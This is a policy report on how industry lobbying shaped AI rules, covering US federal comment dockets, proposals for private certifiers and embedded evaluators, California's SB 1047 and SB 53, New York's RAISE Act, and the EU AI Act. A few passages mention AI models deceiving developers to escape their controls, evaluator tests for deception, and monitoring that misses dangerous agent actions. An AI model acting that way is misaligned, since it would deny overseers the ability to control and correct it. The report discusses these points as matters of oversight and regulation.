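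But shared ideas are weak evidence of who influenced whom. Leach quotes both William Dally, NVIDIA's chief scientist, and Senator Cory Booker comparing AI to a genie that can't be put back in the bottle. Booker said this at the first hearing and Dally at the third, so Booker did not get it from Dally's testimony. Leach's description of the witnesses also needs some care. She counts ten of sixteen participants as industry representatives, but elsewhere says there were 21 witnesses. She also classes the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio as partly from the technology industry, although he had signed a public letter calling for a six-month pause.

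### Who brings evidence to federal agencies

Companies might also gain influence by flooding an agency with technical material that only well-funded groups can produce or check. The legal scholar Wendy Wagner called this "information capture". Tran and colleagues looked for signs of it in public comments on AI.

The researchers identified 40 federal dockets, the public files for a proposed rule or a request for information. Each was strongly related to AI and had led to a government response, such as a report or guidance. The dockets came from ten agencies and contained 13,698 comments. The researchers removed 10,452 comments that were shorter than two pages, most of them from individuals, and then removed duplicates and mass campaigns, which left 2,664. They used a language model to extract the sources each comment cited, and tested its accuracy on comments they had labelled by hand.

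Business commenters cited fewer sources than any other kind of organisation. The table shows the estimated number of citations in a comment of typical length.

| Commenter | Citations | Compared with businesses |
|---|---|---|
| Individuals | 2.5 | 0.6 times |
| Businesses | 4.0 | – |
| Trade associations and coalitions | 6.7 | 1.7 times |
| Government bodies | 8.6 | 2.2 times |
| Civil society organisations | 9.3 | 2.3 times |
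| Universities | 9.6 | 2.4 times |

Businesses mostly cited websites. Universities cited research articles about eight times as often as businesses did, and civil society organisations cited every kind of source at least twice as often as businesses. Trade associations cited legal sources more than three times as often as businesses, and government documents more than twice as often. Many trade associations represent companies, so the figures for businesses alone understate how much evidence the industry supplied.

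Tran and colleagues expected businesses to cite their own work more than other commenters did, as food companies had in an earlier study of public health consultations, but they found no reliable difference. About 56% of the 779 commenters in this part of the analysis cited themselves, but 38 of them accounted for more than half of all self-citations. Those 38 were 13 civil society organisations, 10 businesses, 9 universities and 6 trade associations. Preprints (papers released before peer review) made up 42% of the research that commenters cited, and this share also did not differ reliably between groups. The researchers concluded that the risk of information capture through comments comes from a few organisations that cite themselves heavily, not from industry as a whole.

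This is good evidence that businesses are not overwhelming agencies with studies. Only one of the experts Wei and colleagues interviewed had mentioned that tactic. But the number of citations is a poor measure of how much useful information a comment contains. A developer that describes unpublished tests of its own model may give an agency information that nobody else has, without citing anything. The study also could not show whether officials relied on the evidence, partly because many of the dockets have not led to a regulation.

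Tran and colleagues see a conflict between the industry's calls for evidence-based policy and how little evidence it submits. The criticism is fair for any company that calls for evidence but submits little. But the businesses that wrote the 709 business comments in the sample are not necessarily the ones demanding more evidence.

### Rules that burden rivals

The opposite worry, which draws on Stigler's theory, is that the largest developers want regulation because it would hurt their competitors. Suppose a safety rule costs every developer $20 million a year. That raises costs by 1% for a company that spends $2 billion a year on its models, and by 50% for one that spends $40 million. The larger company could gain more from losing a competitor than it pays to comply.

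A former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that large companies may want the law to require what they already do, because this would add little to their own costs while their competitors would have to catch up. Other experts thought that some companies support regulation because they care about safety, or because it makes them look better than an unpopular competitor. Wei and colleagues also report that many companies support regulation much less in private than in public.

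Most of the experts worried about weak rules or no rules, and only three discussed companies using regulation against competitors. One of the three thought AI companies weren't yet trying this because they hadn't turned their products into a successful business, a reason specific to early 2024. Another thought regulation would add little to the barriers facing newcomers when training a model could cost a billion dollars. Ball, who distrusts central regulators, concedes that technology companies have seldom lobbied in recent decades for rules to keep competitors out.

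A rule can still protect large companies without their asking for it. Many proposals apply to any model above a fixed technical threshold, such as a set amount of computing power used in training. As computing gets cheaper, Ball points out, a threshold that once covered only frontier models will also cover models from smaller firms, which may be unable to afford compliance. He would rather regulate the leading companies than individual models. Lawmakers could raise the threshold regularly, but Ball thinks even that would work badly, because developers now update their models almost every week.

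### Capture as an argument against a central regulator

*Law Proofing the Future* argues that AI is especially prone to regulatory capture because the technology changes quickly, a few companies hold most of the resources, and regulators know less than the firms. It treats this as a reason for caution but does not conclude that all regulation is futile. Ball concludes more specifically that governments should not make a single agency responsible for regulating AI.

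Under his proposal, a legislature would allow several private bodies to certify frontier developers, and the government would authorise and supervise those bodies. Each developer could choose one of them or stay out. The body it chose would check that it met a heightened standard of care. In return, the developer would be protected from lawsuits over its customers' misuse of its models. If a criminal used a certified model to commit fraud, for example, the victims generally could not sue the developer over the fraud.

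Ball argues that a central agency would become a chokepoint, where AI companies or any industry threatened by AI could lobby for rules that suited them. If several private bodies competed instead, winning over one of them would not settle the rules for everyone. He also expects private bodies to adopt new technology faster than an agency would, and to raise money from philanthropists when Congress might not provide enough.

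One objection to Ball's proposal is that developers would choose their own regulator, and a lenient one would attract more of them. Ball includes safeguards against this race to the bottom, but he admits that competition only partly solves the problem of capture. A year before his proposal, Wei and colleagues had warned that companies can capture private auditors too. An auditor may depend on the companies it assesses, or come to share their outlook after years of attending the same events.

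The government would also need people who could tell a strict certifier from a lax one, so the scheme would still require public expertise. And a developer that didn't fear lawsuits would have little reason to join. These problems mean that the risk of capture alone can't settle the choice between the scheme and a central agency, though they don't make the agency better. Wei and colleagues write that it would be unreasonable to infer from their work that capture is inevitable or that all AI regulation will fail.

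### Staff, research money and disclosure

Governments can counter the companies' advantage in information and status most directly by hiring their own technical staff. Ball grants that the British and American AI safety institutes hired capable experts despite government pay scales and slow hiring. Who funds such staff also matters. Technology companies have helped to fund technical advisers in Congress, and the former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that offices with more technical expertise are less likely to support the most extreme regulation. This could be because the advisers spot unworkable ideas or because they bring in the industry's assumptions. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) suggests paying for oversight with a tax on the AI sector, which would give regulators a steadier income without letting individual companies choose the staff.

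Independent research funding can reduce the industry's influence over academics. The evidence that the source of funding matters comes mainly from other fields. Bak-Coleman and colleagues note that studies funded by makers of drugs and medical devices routinely report that the products work better than other studies find. In AI, at least one independent organisation has raised large sums. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, announced in August 2026 that it had secured about $71 million in commitments in six months. But money alone doesn't give researchers access to unreleased models or internal records.

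Lobbying disclosure is a remedy for hidden advocacy, but most of the experts in the 2024 interviews doubted that transparency would be enough. One thought that making officials disclose their meetings with lobbyists would help slightly. Another considered existing American disclosure laws effective and strictly enforced. But Kang found that lobbying reports do not show how much a coalition spent on each policy. Disclosure can also help in research and the media. Readers of the 2024 article on evidence, for example, could have judged it better if it had listed all its authors' affiliations.

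To counter agenda-setting, civil society groups would need access before a law is drafted, not just an invitation to comment later. A policy executive at a European think tank argued that this early stage may matter most because it determines what the draft looks like. Early access takes time, which is a drawback when the technology changes quickly. The experts had few ideas for reducing the influence of status, and many considered it nearly impossible to fix with targeted measures. Wei and colleagues describe all their remedies as preliminary.

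### Evaluators inside the companies

Outside evaluators could reduce the companies' control of information even before the government hires its own experts. According to OpenAI's *strengthening safety with external testing*, the company has supported independent tests of early versions of its models since GPT-4. The outside teams use their own methods to supplement OpenAI's evaluations, and for GPT-5 they assessed risks such as deception and offensive hacking. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests shortly before release are not enough, because some of the worst risks may arise earlier, while a company is using a model internally. Others depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every use of the model. Apollo therefore wants evaluators to work inside companies with the same access as employees.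 It had an interest in the idea because it was preparing to become such an evaluator itself.

In October 2026 Anthropic began giving a team from METR employee-like access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company cannot publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it could help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive. METR's team can examine this material and publish its conclusions. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six evaluators received company equipment and workspace. According to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026), Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require them to redact certain sensitive findings. Anthropic's other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

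The power to redact could matter even if a company uses it honestly. If an evaluator found that a company's monitoring missed 20% of dangerous actions by its AI agents, the company might remove the figure because attackers could exploit it. The public report might still call the monitoring inadequate, but readers could not tell whether it missed 20% or 2%, so they would have to trust the evaluator's judgement of how serious the problem was.

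Amodei compared the arrangement to the supervisors whom banking regulators place inside banks. SE Gyges (2026) rejects the comparison in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, arguing that METR has too few staff and too little independence, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority it has. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those companies' staff. It is more independent financially. METR says in *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* that it accepts no payment for its risk assessments, although companies give it free access to their models.

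SE Gyges is right that METR lacks a bank supervisor's authority. A supervisor works for a government that can penalise the bank, whereas METR can only publish its findings and rely on others to act. A law could require developers to admit evaluators and forbid them to remove one for a critical report. It would still have to let companies protect some secrets, because attackers can target evaluators too. In 2026 attackers stole one of METR's access keys for public AI models and later probed its systems for weaknesses, although METR believes they obtained no sensitive information. The law could therefore let an independent official, instead of the company, decide which redactions are justified.

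## What did lobbying do to the frontier AI laws of California and New York?

California and New York passed the first American laws on frontier AI development, and neither requires companies to let outsiders check their models. A 2024 California bill would have required yearly audits. Between 2024 and 2026, lawmakers in the two states dropped audits, large fines and a ban on releasing dangerous models, while AI companies, investors and trade groups lobbied for weaker rules. The governors, the bills' sponsors and the experts who advised California also influenced the result.

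### SB 1047 and the veto

Scott Wiener, a state senator from San Francisco, wrote SB 1047 to prevent disasters such as an AI-assisted biological attack. The final text (California Legislature, *Senate Bill No. 1047*, 2024) covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations at a cost above $100 million. Before training such a model, a developer had to write a safety protocol and be able to shut the model down completely. Before releasing it, the developer had to assess whether it could cause "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a chemical weapon, and could not release it if that risk was unreasonable.

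Google, OpenAI and Meta opposed the bill. So did the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and Chamber of Progress, a technology trade group that called it "based on science fiction fantasies". According to Pluribus News' *AI advocacy signals new tech industry lobbying chapter in California*, the bill had more than 150 opponents, who outnumbered supporters by over three to one. Some opponents said developers could go to jail if customers misused their products, which Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance* calls misleading.

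Not every company opposed SB 1047. After Wiener amended the bill in response to industry feedback, Anthropic wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that its benefits "likely outweigh its costs". Elon Musk, whose company xAI builds frontier models, gave it a lukewarm endorsement. Some amendments made the bill stricter. In its 2024 analysis, *SB 1047*, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection proposed outside audits from 2028, and the final text required them from 2026.

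The legislature passed the bill in August 2024. Its opponents had lost in both chambers and now needed to persuade only Newsom, who vetoed it in September. *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), the same committee's analysis of Wiener's next bill, reprints his veto message. Newsom argued that a law covering only the largest models could create "a false sense of security", because smaller ones might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill would impose strict standards on a large model even when people used it for basic tasks. He agreed that California should not wait for a catastrophe, but he wanted rules based on more evidence.

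### The governor's experts

Newsom asked three people to lead a report on how to regulate frontier models: Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, who had opposed SB 1047; Jennifer Chayes of Berkeley; and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who heads the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. They published it in June 2025 as *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025).

Bommasani and colleagues proposed a "trust but verify" approach, in which companies disclose more about their models and others can check the disclosures. They took no position on any bill. They found that the industry had not settled on norms of transparency, and that the public knew too little about how companies obtained data, secured their models and tested them before release. They mainly recommended published safety information, third-party evaluation, whistleblower protection, and a system for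 reporting harm after release. They also wanted legal protection for outside researchers who test models.

The experts advised lawmakers to make any threshold easy to change, since a measure like computing power might stop identifying the riskiest models. They were also wary of thresholds based on company size, because a small firm can build a powerful model. As Transformer notes, most of this resembled the bill Newsom had just vetoed, except that the experts said little about legal liability.

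### What lawmakers cut from SB 53

Wiener's second bill, SB 53, relied on disclosure and left out SB 1047's liability for catastrophic harm. In the summer of 2025 it still contained outside audits, though only from 2030, and fines of up to $10 million. Lawmakers then rewrote it in late August and early September, shortly before the final votes. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed the changes and explained that they were meant "to address opposition concerns". Among other things, lawmakers:

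- removed the audits;
- cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million;
- raised the revenue at which a company counts as a large developer from $100 million to $500 million;
- took contractors out of the whistleblower protections;
- replaced the attorney general's power to update who is covered with yearly advice from the Department of Technology;
- limited several kinds of reportable incident to those that had already caused harm.

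The last change matters most for thefts of a frontier model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds. Thomas Woodside of the Secure AI Project, one of the bill's sponsoring groups, points out that someone with full control of a model can train its safeguards away. SB 1047 would have given the developer 72 hours to report a theft that clearly raised the risk of critical harm. SB 53 requires the developer to report a theft only if someone dies or is injured as a result, so the state may not hear of it until months later, after the thieves have used the model in a deadly attack.

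One late change made the bill stricter by lowering the number of deaths or serious injuries that counts as a catastrophe from 100 to 50, after a member of the Assembly questioned the higher figure.

This time the opponents included Chamber of Progress, the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Consumer Technology Association. The California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association said they would oppose the bill unless lawmakers amended it further. OpenAI asked Newsom to treat a developer as compliant if it had signed the European Union's code of practice for AI models or a safety agreement with a federal agency. Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, backed a new super PAC called Leading the Future, and Meta set up one of its own. But the companies campaigned less publicly than in 2024, and Transformer reports that they made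 most of their complaints in Wiener's office.

Anthropic supported SB 53, along with labour unions, the University of California and many AI safety groups. It argued that without a legal duty to disclose, competition could push companies to cut back their safety programmes. It also told lawmakers that the bill would formalise what it and other frontier companies already did. A former congressional staffer had told Wei and colleagues that a law formalising existing practice costs a company little. Anthropic spent $200,000 on lobbying over the bill.

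The opponents got only some of what they wanted. The three trade groups that sought amendments still considered a $1 million fine excessive for what might be a paperwork error. They wanted at least 60 days to correct a violation and no special whistleblower rules for AI. They also argued, citing the governor's experts, that the law should cover small developers of dangerous models. The signed law, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), grants none of these requests. It gives OpenAI only a small part of what it sought. The state may accept a federal standard in place of its own, but only for incident reports and only if the federal standard is at least about as strict. The Assembly passed the bill by 57 votes to 7 and the Senate by 29 to 8, and Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025.

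### Who asked for the late edits

The San Francisco Public Press, a local news outlet, tried to find out who had requested each change. Wiener told the outlet that he could not recall many of the details, and a spokesperson said the office was "unable to answer these questions". Another of Wiener's aides said the changes came from discussions with the governor's office, technology companies, advocacy groups, safety experts and academics. The aide confirmed that Anthropic had given technical assistance and that Wiener had talked with TechNet.

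The outlet then requested the legislature's records. It received letters that companies and groups had sent to committees, but no communications with Wiener or his staff, which California law allows lawmakers to withhold. The public can therefore see what changed and which groups objected, but not who drafted the new wording, what they offered or threatened, or whether the governor's office made its own demands.

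Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, an advocacy group that co-sponsored the bill, told the San Francisco Public Press that AI companies had warned Wiener's team about the harm whistleblowers could do by revealing trade secrets. Gandhi thought the concern was partly fair and said his side had looked for a balance, so at least one of the bill's sponsors accepted the argument for narrower protection.

The same investigation overstates how narrow the protection became. It lists people who speak up before any harm occurs as unprotected, but the law protects a covered employee who reasonably believes that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. An engineer who handles safety incidents could be protected for reporting, before any attack, that a model might help someone make a nerve agent. A contractor who reported the same problem would not be protected.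 The engineer would also be unprotected if the danger fell short of the law's threshold of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage, unless the company had also broken another of the law's rules.

### How New York adopted California's text

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, sponsored by State Senator Andrew Gounardes and Assembly member Alex Bores, in June 2025. According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, the original bill included third-party reviews and protection for employees who reported risks. Both had been dropped by the time it passed. The text that passed, reproduced in AGORA's *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)* (2025), still banned releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and it allowed fines of up to $30 million.

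New York's governor can wait until the end of the year to sign a bill, so opponents had six months after the vote to lobby Governor Kathy Hochul. She can also sign a bill on condition that the legislature later passes "chapter amendments", which she negotiates with the sponsors in private.

The San Francisco Public Press (2026) reports that Leading the Future and OpenAI urged New York Governor Kathy Hochul to bring the RAISE Act into line with California's SB 53. The American Innovators Network, which Andreessen Horowitz supports, spent more than $100,000 on online advertisements and sent New Yorkers text messages warning that the act would destroy jobs. Hochul raised campaign money in San Francisco with help from the investor Ron Conway, a principal backer of Leading the Future. Supporters of the act also raised money for Hochul. Alex Bores, the act's sponsor in the State Assembly, co-hosted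 a dinner with AI experts and engineers that raised nearly $250,000 for her re-election. Leading the Future later campaigned against Bores when he ran for Congress.

Hochul first proposed replacing the whole bill with wording taken almost entirely from SB 53. The sponsors recovered some of their original provisions, including the 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents. Hochul signed the act on 19 December 2025 and the amendments on 27 March 2026. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) quotes her objection that the original bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity".

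The final text, the New York State Legislature's *A. 9449*, cut the fines by 90% and removed the ban on risky releases. It also adopted California's definition of an incident, so developers no longer have to report a theft of model weights unless it leads to death or injury. But the rewrite also added a new office in the Department of Financial Services, which will oversee the act and can write detailed rules and consider further reporting requirements. Large developers must register with the office and pay its costs. California's law has no equivalent, and neither did the bill that New York's legislature first passed. The San Francisco Public Press overlooked these additions when it concluded that the two states' laws were nearly indistinguishable in effect.

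### The four texts compared

Some published comparisons use an earlier draft of the RAISE Act. The California committee's analysis, for example, lists whistleblower protections that were not in the bill as passed. The table is based on the text of the bills.

| | SB 1047 as passed (vetoed) | SB 53 as signed | RAISE as passed | RAISE as amended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Who is covered** | Developers of models trained with over 10²⁶ operations at a cost above $100m, or of costly adapted versions | Developers of models trained with over 10²⁶ operations; the main duties apply only above $500m in yearly revenue | Developers that have spent over $100m in total on computing power to train frontier models | As SB 53, for models developed, deployed or operating in New York |
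| **Testing duties** | Assess the risk of critical harm before release and keep repeatable test records; no release at unreasonable risk | No specific tests; large developers publish how they assess catastrophic risk, with summaries of results | Describe a testing procedure and keep repeatable test records; no release at unreasonable risk | As SB 53 |
| **Shutdown ability** | Required before training begins | None | None | None |
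| **Outside audits** | Every year from 2026 | None; large developers describe how they use third parties | None | As SB 53 |
| **Incident reporting** | Within 72 hours, including events that only raise the risk of critical harm | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if life is in imminent danger; mostly after harm | Within 72 hours, including events that only raise the risk of critical harm | Within 72 hours, or 24 if life is in imminent danger; mostly after harm |
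| **Whistleblower protection** | Employees and officers, plus contractors and unpaid advisers who work on risk | Employees who work on the risk of safety incidents | None | None |
| **Liability and penalties** | If a violation causes harm or an imminent threat, up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training, then 30%; also damages and court orders | Up to $1m per violation, for large developers only | Up to $10m, then $30m; also court orders | Up to $1m, then $3m, for large developers only; $1,000 a day for failing to register |

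Both final laws mostly require developers to report incidents only after harm has occurred. The one exception is that developers must also report a model that deceives them to escape their controls, if this happens outside a test and shows that the risk of catastrophe has materially increased.

The fines are not directly comparable because SB 1047's largest penalties would have applied only when a violation led to harm or an imminent threat, while SB 53's apply even if nobody gets hurt. If a company spent $1 billion on computing power to train a model and its violation then caused deaths, SB 1047 would have allowed a first penalty of up to $100 million. The maximum under SB 53 is $1 million, which is 0.2% of yearly revenue for the smallest company that can be fined. That fine is for violating SB 53 itself, and victims can still sue under other laws.

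### Did lobbying cause the cuts?

The evidence that lobbying influenced these laws is strongest for the last-minute changes to SB 53, because the Assembly committee linked them to the opponents' concerns. This evidence does not show capture as Carpenter and Moss define it, because some of those concerns were reasonable. For instance, the trade groups warned that hackers might steal the risk assessments that companies send to the state.

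The governors' own objections explain some of the weakening. But Newsom had criticised SB 1047 for covering only very large models and ignoring how people use them, and he signed SB 53, which does both. He had also complained that SB 1047's standards were too stringent, so he may have wanted lighter rules. His reasons for wanting them are harder to establish. The head of Chamber of Progress predicted the veto, saying that Newsom saw the technology industry as the "crown jewel" of the state's economy. A governor who thinks that way may side with the companies without being lobbied. Jim Steyer, the founder of the children's advocacy group Common Sense Media, thought the real consideration was Newsom's need for the industry's money. Neither offered direct evidence of Newsom's motives.

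Hochul's complaint about vagueness could explain why she replaced a ban on "unreasonable risk" with a list of documents to publish, but not why the maximum fine for a first violation fell from $10 million to $1 million. She may have wanted companies to face similar rules in both states, but Leading the Future and OpenAI had asked for the same thing. Gounardes said that he felt "a lot of pressure" from venture capitalists during the negotiations, and that Hochul's office insisted on California's approach. He had reason to blame others for a compromise he had accepted, but his account fits the text Hochul first proposed.

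Disagreement among experts explains the missing liability provisions better than it explains the missing audits. Li had opposed SB 1047, and she and her colleagues largely left liability out of their report, so Wiener could not claim their support for it. But they supported independent evaluation, and the Assembly committee noted that the audits were consistent with their advice. The committee mentioned no technical reason for removing the audits.

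The sponsors also made choices of their own. Wiener needed a bill that Newsom would sign, and he wrote to several AI companies asking how to improve it. Gounardes called the New York deal a pragmatic compromise. But earlier lobbying can make a sponsor cautious. Companies may have persuaded Newsom to veto SB 1047, and Wiener may then have left liability out of SB 53 because he expected another veto. In that case, lobbying caused the omission, even though no record from 2025 would show a company asking for it. If Newsom would have vetoed SB 1047 anyway, lobbying did not cause the omission. The public evidence does not show which happened.

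Lobbying therefore probably caused many of the late cuts in California and contributed to those in New York, but its part in the 2024 veto is uncertain. Baumgartner and colleagues found that in Washington the president's position mattered more than either side's money, and the governors were just as important in these two states. In each state the industry failed to stop the legislature from passing a bill, then gained most in the stages where the governor had the final say or few people were watching.

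Public support did not prevent this. The San Francisco Public Press reported that 84% of New Yorkers backed the RAISE Act in polls, and that 73 of the 79 letters legislators received about it were in favor. Such support may have made it politically harder for Hochul to veto the act, but it gave voters no influence over the definition of an incident, which she and the sponsors negotiated in private. This fits Culpepper's theory that business does best on questions the public isn't following, even when the wider subject is popular.

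### How the laws do on the four tests

California and New York both adopted frontier AI laws, which contradicts the prediction that lobbying would prevent them. The laws may not last, since President Trump signed an order in December 2025 directing the federal government to challenge state AI laws in court.

The two laws do less well at keeping binding provisions. The most important one left requires a large developer to publish a safety framework and follow it. A company that promises outside tests before every release and then skips them can be fined, whereas a voluntary promise carried no such penalty. But the company writes the framework itself, so the following year it could drop the promise, publish its reasons within 30 days, and release its next model without the tests. Gluck (2026) notes in *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act* that neither law explicitly requires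 any specific test. Smaller developers of frontier models also have to report incidents, but the fines don't apply to them.

There is little evidence yet on how well either law is enforced. SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. Only the attorney general can seek fines under it, and without audits the state depends on companies' own reports and on employees who speak up. Incident reports and whistleblower reports are exempt from public records requests, and the state's first anonymized summaries of them are not due until January 2027, so the public cannot use the law's own reporting to judge compliance in its first year. New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027, and its new office will publish its first report a year later. That office may enforce its law better than California does, because it has guaranteed funding and can write rules without returning to the legislature.

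The laws' effect on harm will take longer to judge, because catastrophes on the scale they describe are rare and a few years without one would prove little. The immediate effect on the leading companies is probably modest, since California's legislature found that the major developers were already publishing safety frameworks voluntarily. California's law could do more good if competitive pressure later leads one of them to want to stop. Woodside also expects the disclosures to provide evidence that helps in writing better rules.

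## What did lobbying do to the European Union's AI Act?

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, has stricter rules for frontier models than California or New York. In 2023 companies tried to keep those rules out of the Act, then they tried to soften the code that spells them out, and then to postpone them. They won something each time, but the biggest concessions went to businesses that use AI in fields such as recruitment and machinery, and frontier developers got much less.

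### How the Act works

The Act grades uses of AI by risk. The European Commission's *AI Act*, an official overview, lists nine banned practices, including social scoring and the untargeted scraping of photographs to build facial recognition databases. High-risk uses, such as sorting job applications or scoring exams, are legal, but the system's provider must manage the risks, document the system and allow for human oversight. Chatbots must tell users that they are not human. The Act adds no new duties for most other uses.

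Separate rules govern the development of general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks. Every provider of such a model must document it, adopt a copyright policy, and publish a summary of the content used to train it (European Commission, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, 2026). Providers of the most advanced models, which may pose "systemic risk", must also assess and reduce dangers such as biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. The Act presumes systemic risk when training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, a tenth of California's threshold.

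The AI Office, part of the Commission, enforces the rules for models. According to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), it can fine a provider up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide yearly turnover, whichever is higher. It could therefore fine a company with a turnover of €20 billion up to €600 million, while California can fine the same company at most $1 million per violation.

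### The 2023 fight over general-purpose models

The Commission's first draft, from 2021, had no special rules for general-purpose models. The release of ChatGPT changed the debate, and in June 2023 the European Parliament voted to require every developer of such models to identify and reduce foreseeable risks.

US companies wanted the Act's duties to fall mainly on businesses that put the models to risky uses. OpenAI told EU officials in 2022 that its GPT-3 model was not high-risk in itself, according to documents that TIME obtained, and Google and Microsoft made similar arguments. In May 2023 Sam Altman said that OpenAI might leave Europe if it could not comply, but he took this back within days.

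European start-ups probably had more influence, because their governments hoped they would rival American companies. Mistral, founded in Paris in 2023, argued that the law should regulate products rather than the models underlying them. One of its advisers, Cédric O, had been France's digital minister until 2022. Aleph Alpha took a similar position in Germany. In November 2023 the French, German and Italian governments proposed replacing binding rules for these models with codes of conduct that would initially carry no penalties.

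The three governments that wanted self-regulation failed to get it, and the deal negotiators reached in December kept binding duties and fines. Under the EU's voting rules, it takes at least four governments to block a law, however large they are, and the Parliament would not accept self-regulation. In California and New York, by contrast, the industry needed to win over only the governor in each state.

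The companies got a narrower law. The Parliament had wanted risk duties for every general-purpose model, but the final Act applies them only above the systemic-risk threshold, which few models had reached at the time. Openly released models below the threshold are exempt from some of the paperwork. Companies could also show compliance by following a code of practice, whose text they could also lobby over.

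It is hard to say how much of this the start-ups caused. The French and German governments already wanted a European AI industry, so they might have resisted the rules without hearing from Mistral or Aleph Alpha. After Mistral announced a partnership with Microsoft in February 2024, some members of the European Parliament asked whether it had also been speaking for American interests. But the two companies could have disliked the same rules without coordinating.

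### Who signed the code of practice

Independent experts drafted the code in consultation with about 1,000 participants and published it in July 2025, more than two months late. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Signing is voluntary, but a company that refuses must show in some other way that it complies with the Act.

The Computer & Communications Industry Association, whose members include Google and Meta, objected to compulsory outside assessment and to the copyright commitments. The industry made some progress in the third draft, which made it optional to assess certain risks, such as large-scale discrimination. Members of the Parliament who had negotiated the Act protested.

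The final code still requires outside evaluation of models with systemic risk, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the company cannot find a qualified evaluator. It also gives companies five days to report a serious security breach, including the theft of a model's weights. The laws of California and New York are weaker on both points.

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Mistral and Aleph Alpha were among the first companies to sign the code of practice. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused to sign, saying that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. Its refusal suggests that signing would have required something the company did not want to give. The other companies' signatures are harder to interpret, because many of those companies already published safety frameworks and signing offered easier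 dealings with the AI Office.

### What the Digital Omnibus changed

In July 2025 more than 40 heads of European companies, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral, asked the Commission to pause the high-risk rules and the rules for general-purpose models for two years. The next day Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesman, ruled out any pause. But in November the Commission proposed a bill, the Digital Omnibus on AI, that would delay the high-risk rules.

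White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026) explains that lawmakers separated this bill from a wider package on privacy and data so that it could pass before the high-risk rules began. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026) records that Parliament voted 423 to 57 in favour of the bill on 16 June 2026, with 174 abstentions. The Council, which represents the member states, approved it on 29 June. The law took effect on 27 July, six days before the first of the old deadlines.

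| | Before the Omnibus | After the Omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| **High-risk uses, such as hiring, credit and policing** | Duties from 2 August 2026 | Duties from 2 December 2027 |
| **High-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices** | Duties from 2 August 2027 | Duties from 2 August 2028 |
| **Machinery** | The Act's high-risk rules apply directly | Machinery law will impose matching requirements by 2 August 2028 |
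| **Machine-readable marks on AI-generated content** | From 2 August 2026 | The same, but 2 December 2026 for systems already on the market |
| **Relief for smaller firms** | Small and medium-sized firms | Also somewhat larger firms, called small mid-caps |
| **"Nudifier" apps** | No explicit ban | Banned from 2 December 2026 |
| **General-purpose models** | Duties from August 2025, enforceable from August 2026 | No change to duties or dates |

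The relief for smaller firms includes simpler documentation, lighter quality controls and lower penalties. The Omnibus also narrowed the definition of a safety component, and being one is among the main ways a system becomes high-risk. Software that decides when a lift must stop for safety would still count, but software that only reduces waiting times would not, provided that nobody gets hurt if it fails. Lawmakers also softened the Act's duty on AI literacy, so employers must now support their staff's knowledge of AI instead of ensuring it.

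Companies did not get everything the Commission had offered them. The Commission had proposed to end the registration requirement for systems that fall into a high-risk category but that their providers judge not to be high-risk. Lawmakers kept the requirement but simplified it. EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) notes that they also shortened the proposed six-month grace period for marking AI-generated content.

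The ban on nudifiers made the Act stricter. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the text of the Omnibus, bans AI systems intended to make child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. It also bans systems that foreseeably and repeatedly produce such material if the provider lacks reasonable safeguards. The maker of an ordinary image generator could therefore break the law unintentionally if users could easily undress people in photographs with it and the maker did nothing effective to stop them. A few months before the vote, xAI's chatbot Grok had caused an international scandal by undressing real women in pictures. As Culpepper's theory would predict, lawmakers added a ban on a subject the public cared about and eased rules that few voters had heard of.

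The Omnibus mostly increased supervision of frontier developers. The AI Office is now generally the only supervisor of AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, and of AI built into very large online platforms. But the Omnibus also removed the Commission's power to approve a code of practice by a formal act, which could have given the code force throughout the EU, even for companies that refused to sign it.

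### Lobbying and the other explanations

The official explanation for the delay is that Europe was not ready. The technical standards that were supposed to tell high-risk providers how to, for instance, test a system's accuracy were late, and so were national authorities. Member states had until August 2025 to tell the Commission which office would be their contact point, but only eight of the 27 had done so by March 2026, as 高 reported in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (2026). Even willing companies would have struggled to comply in August 2026.

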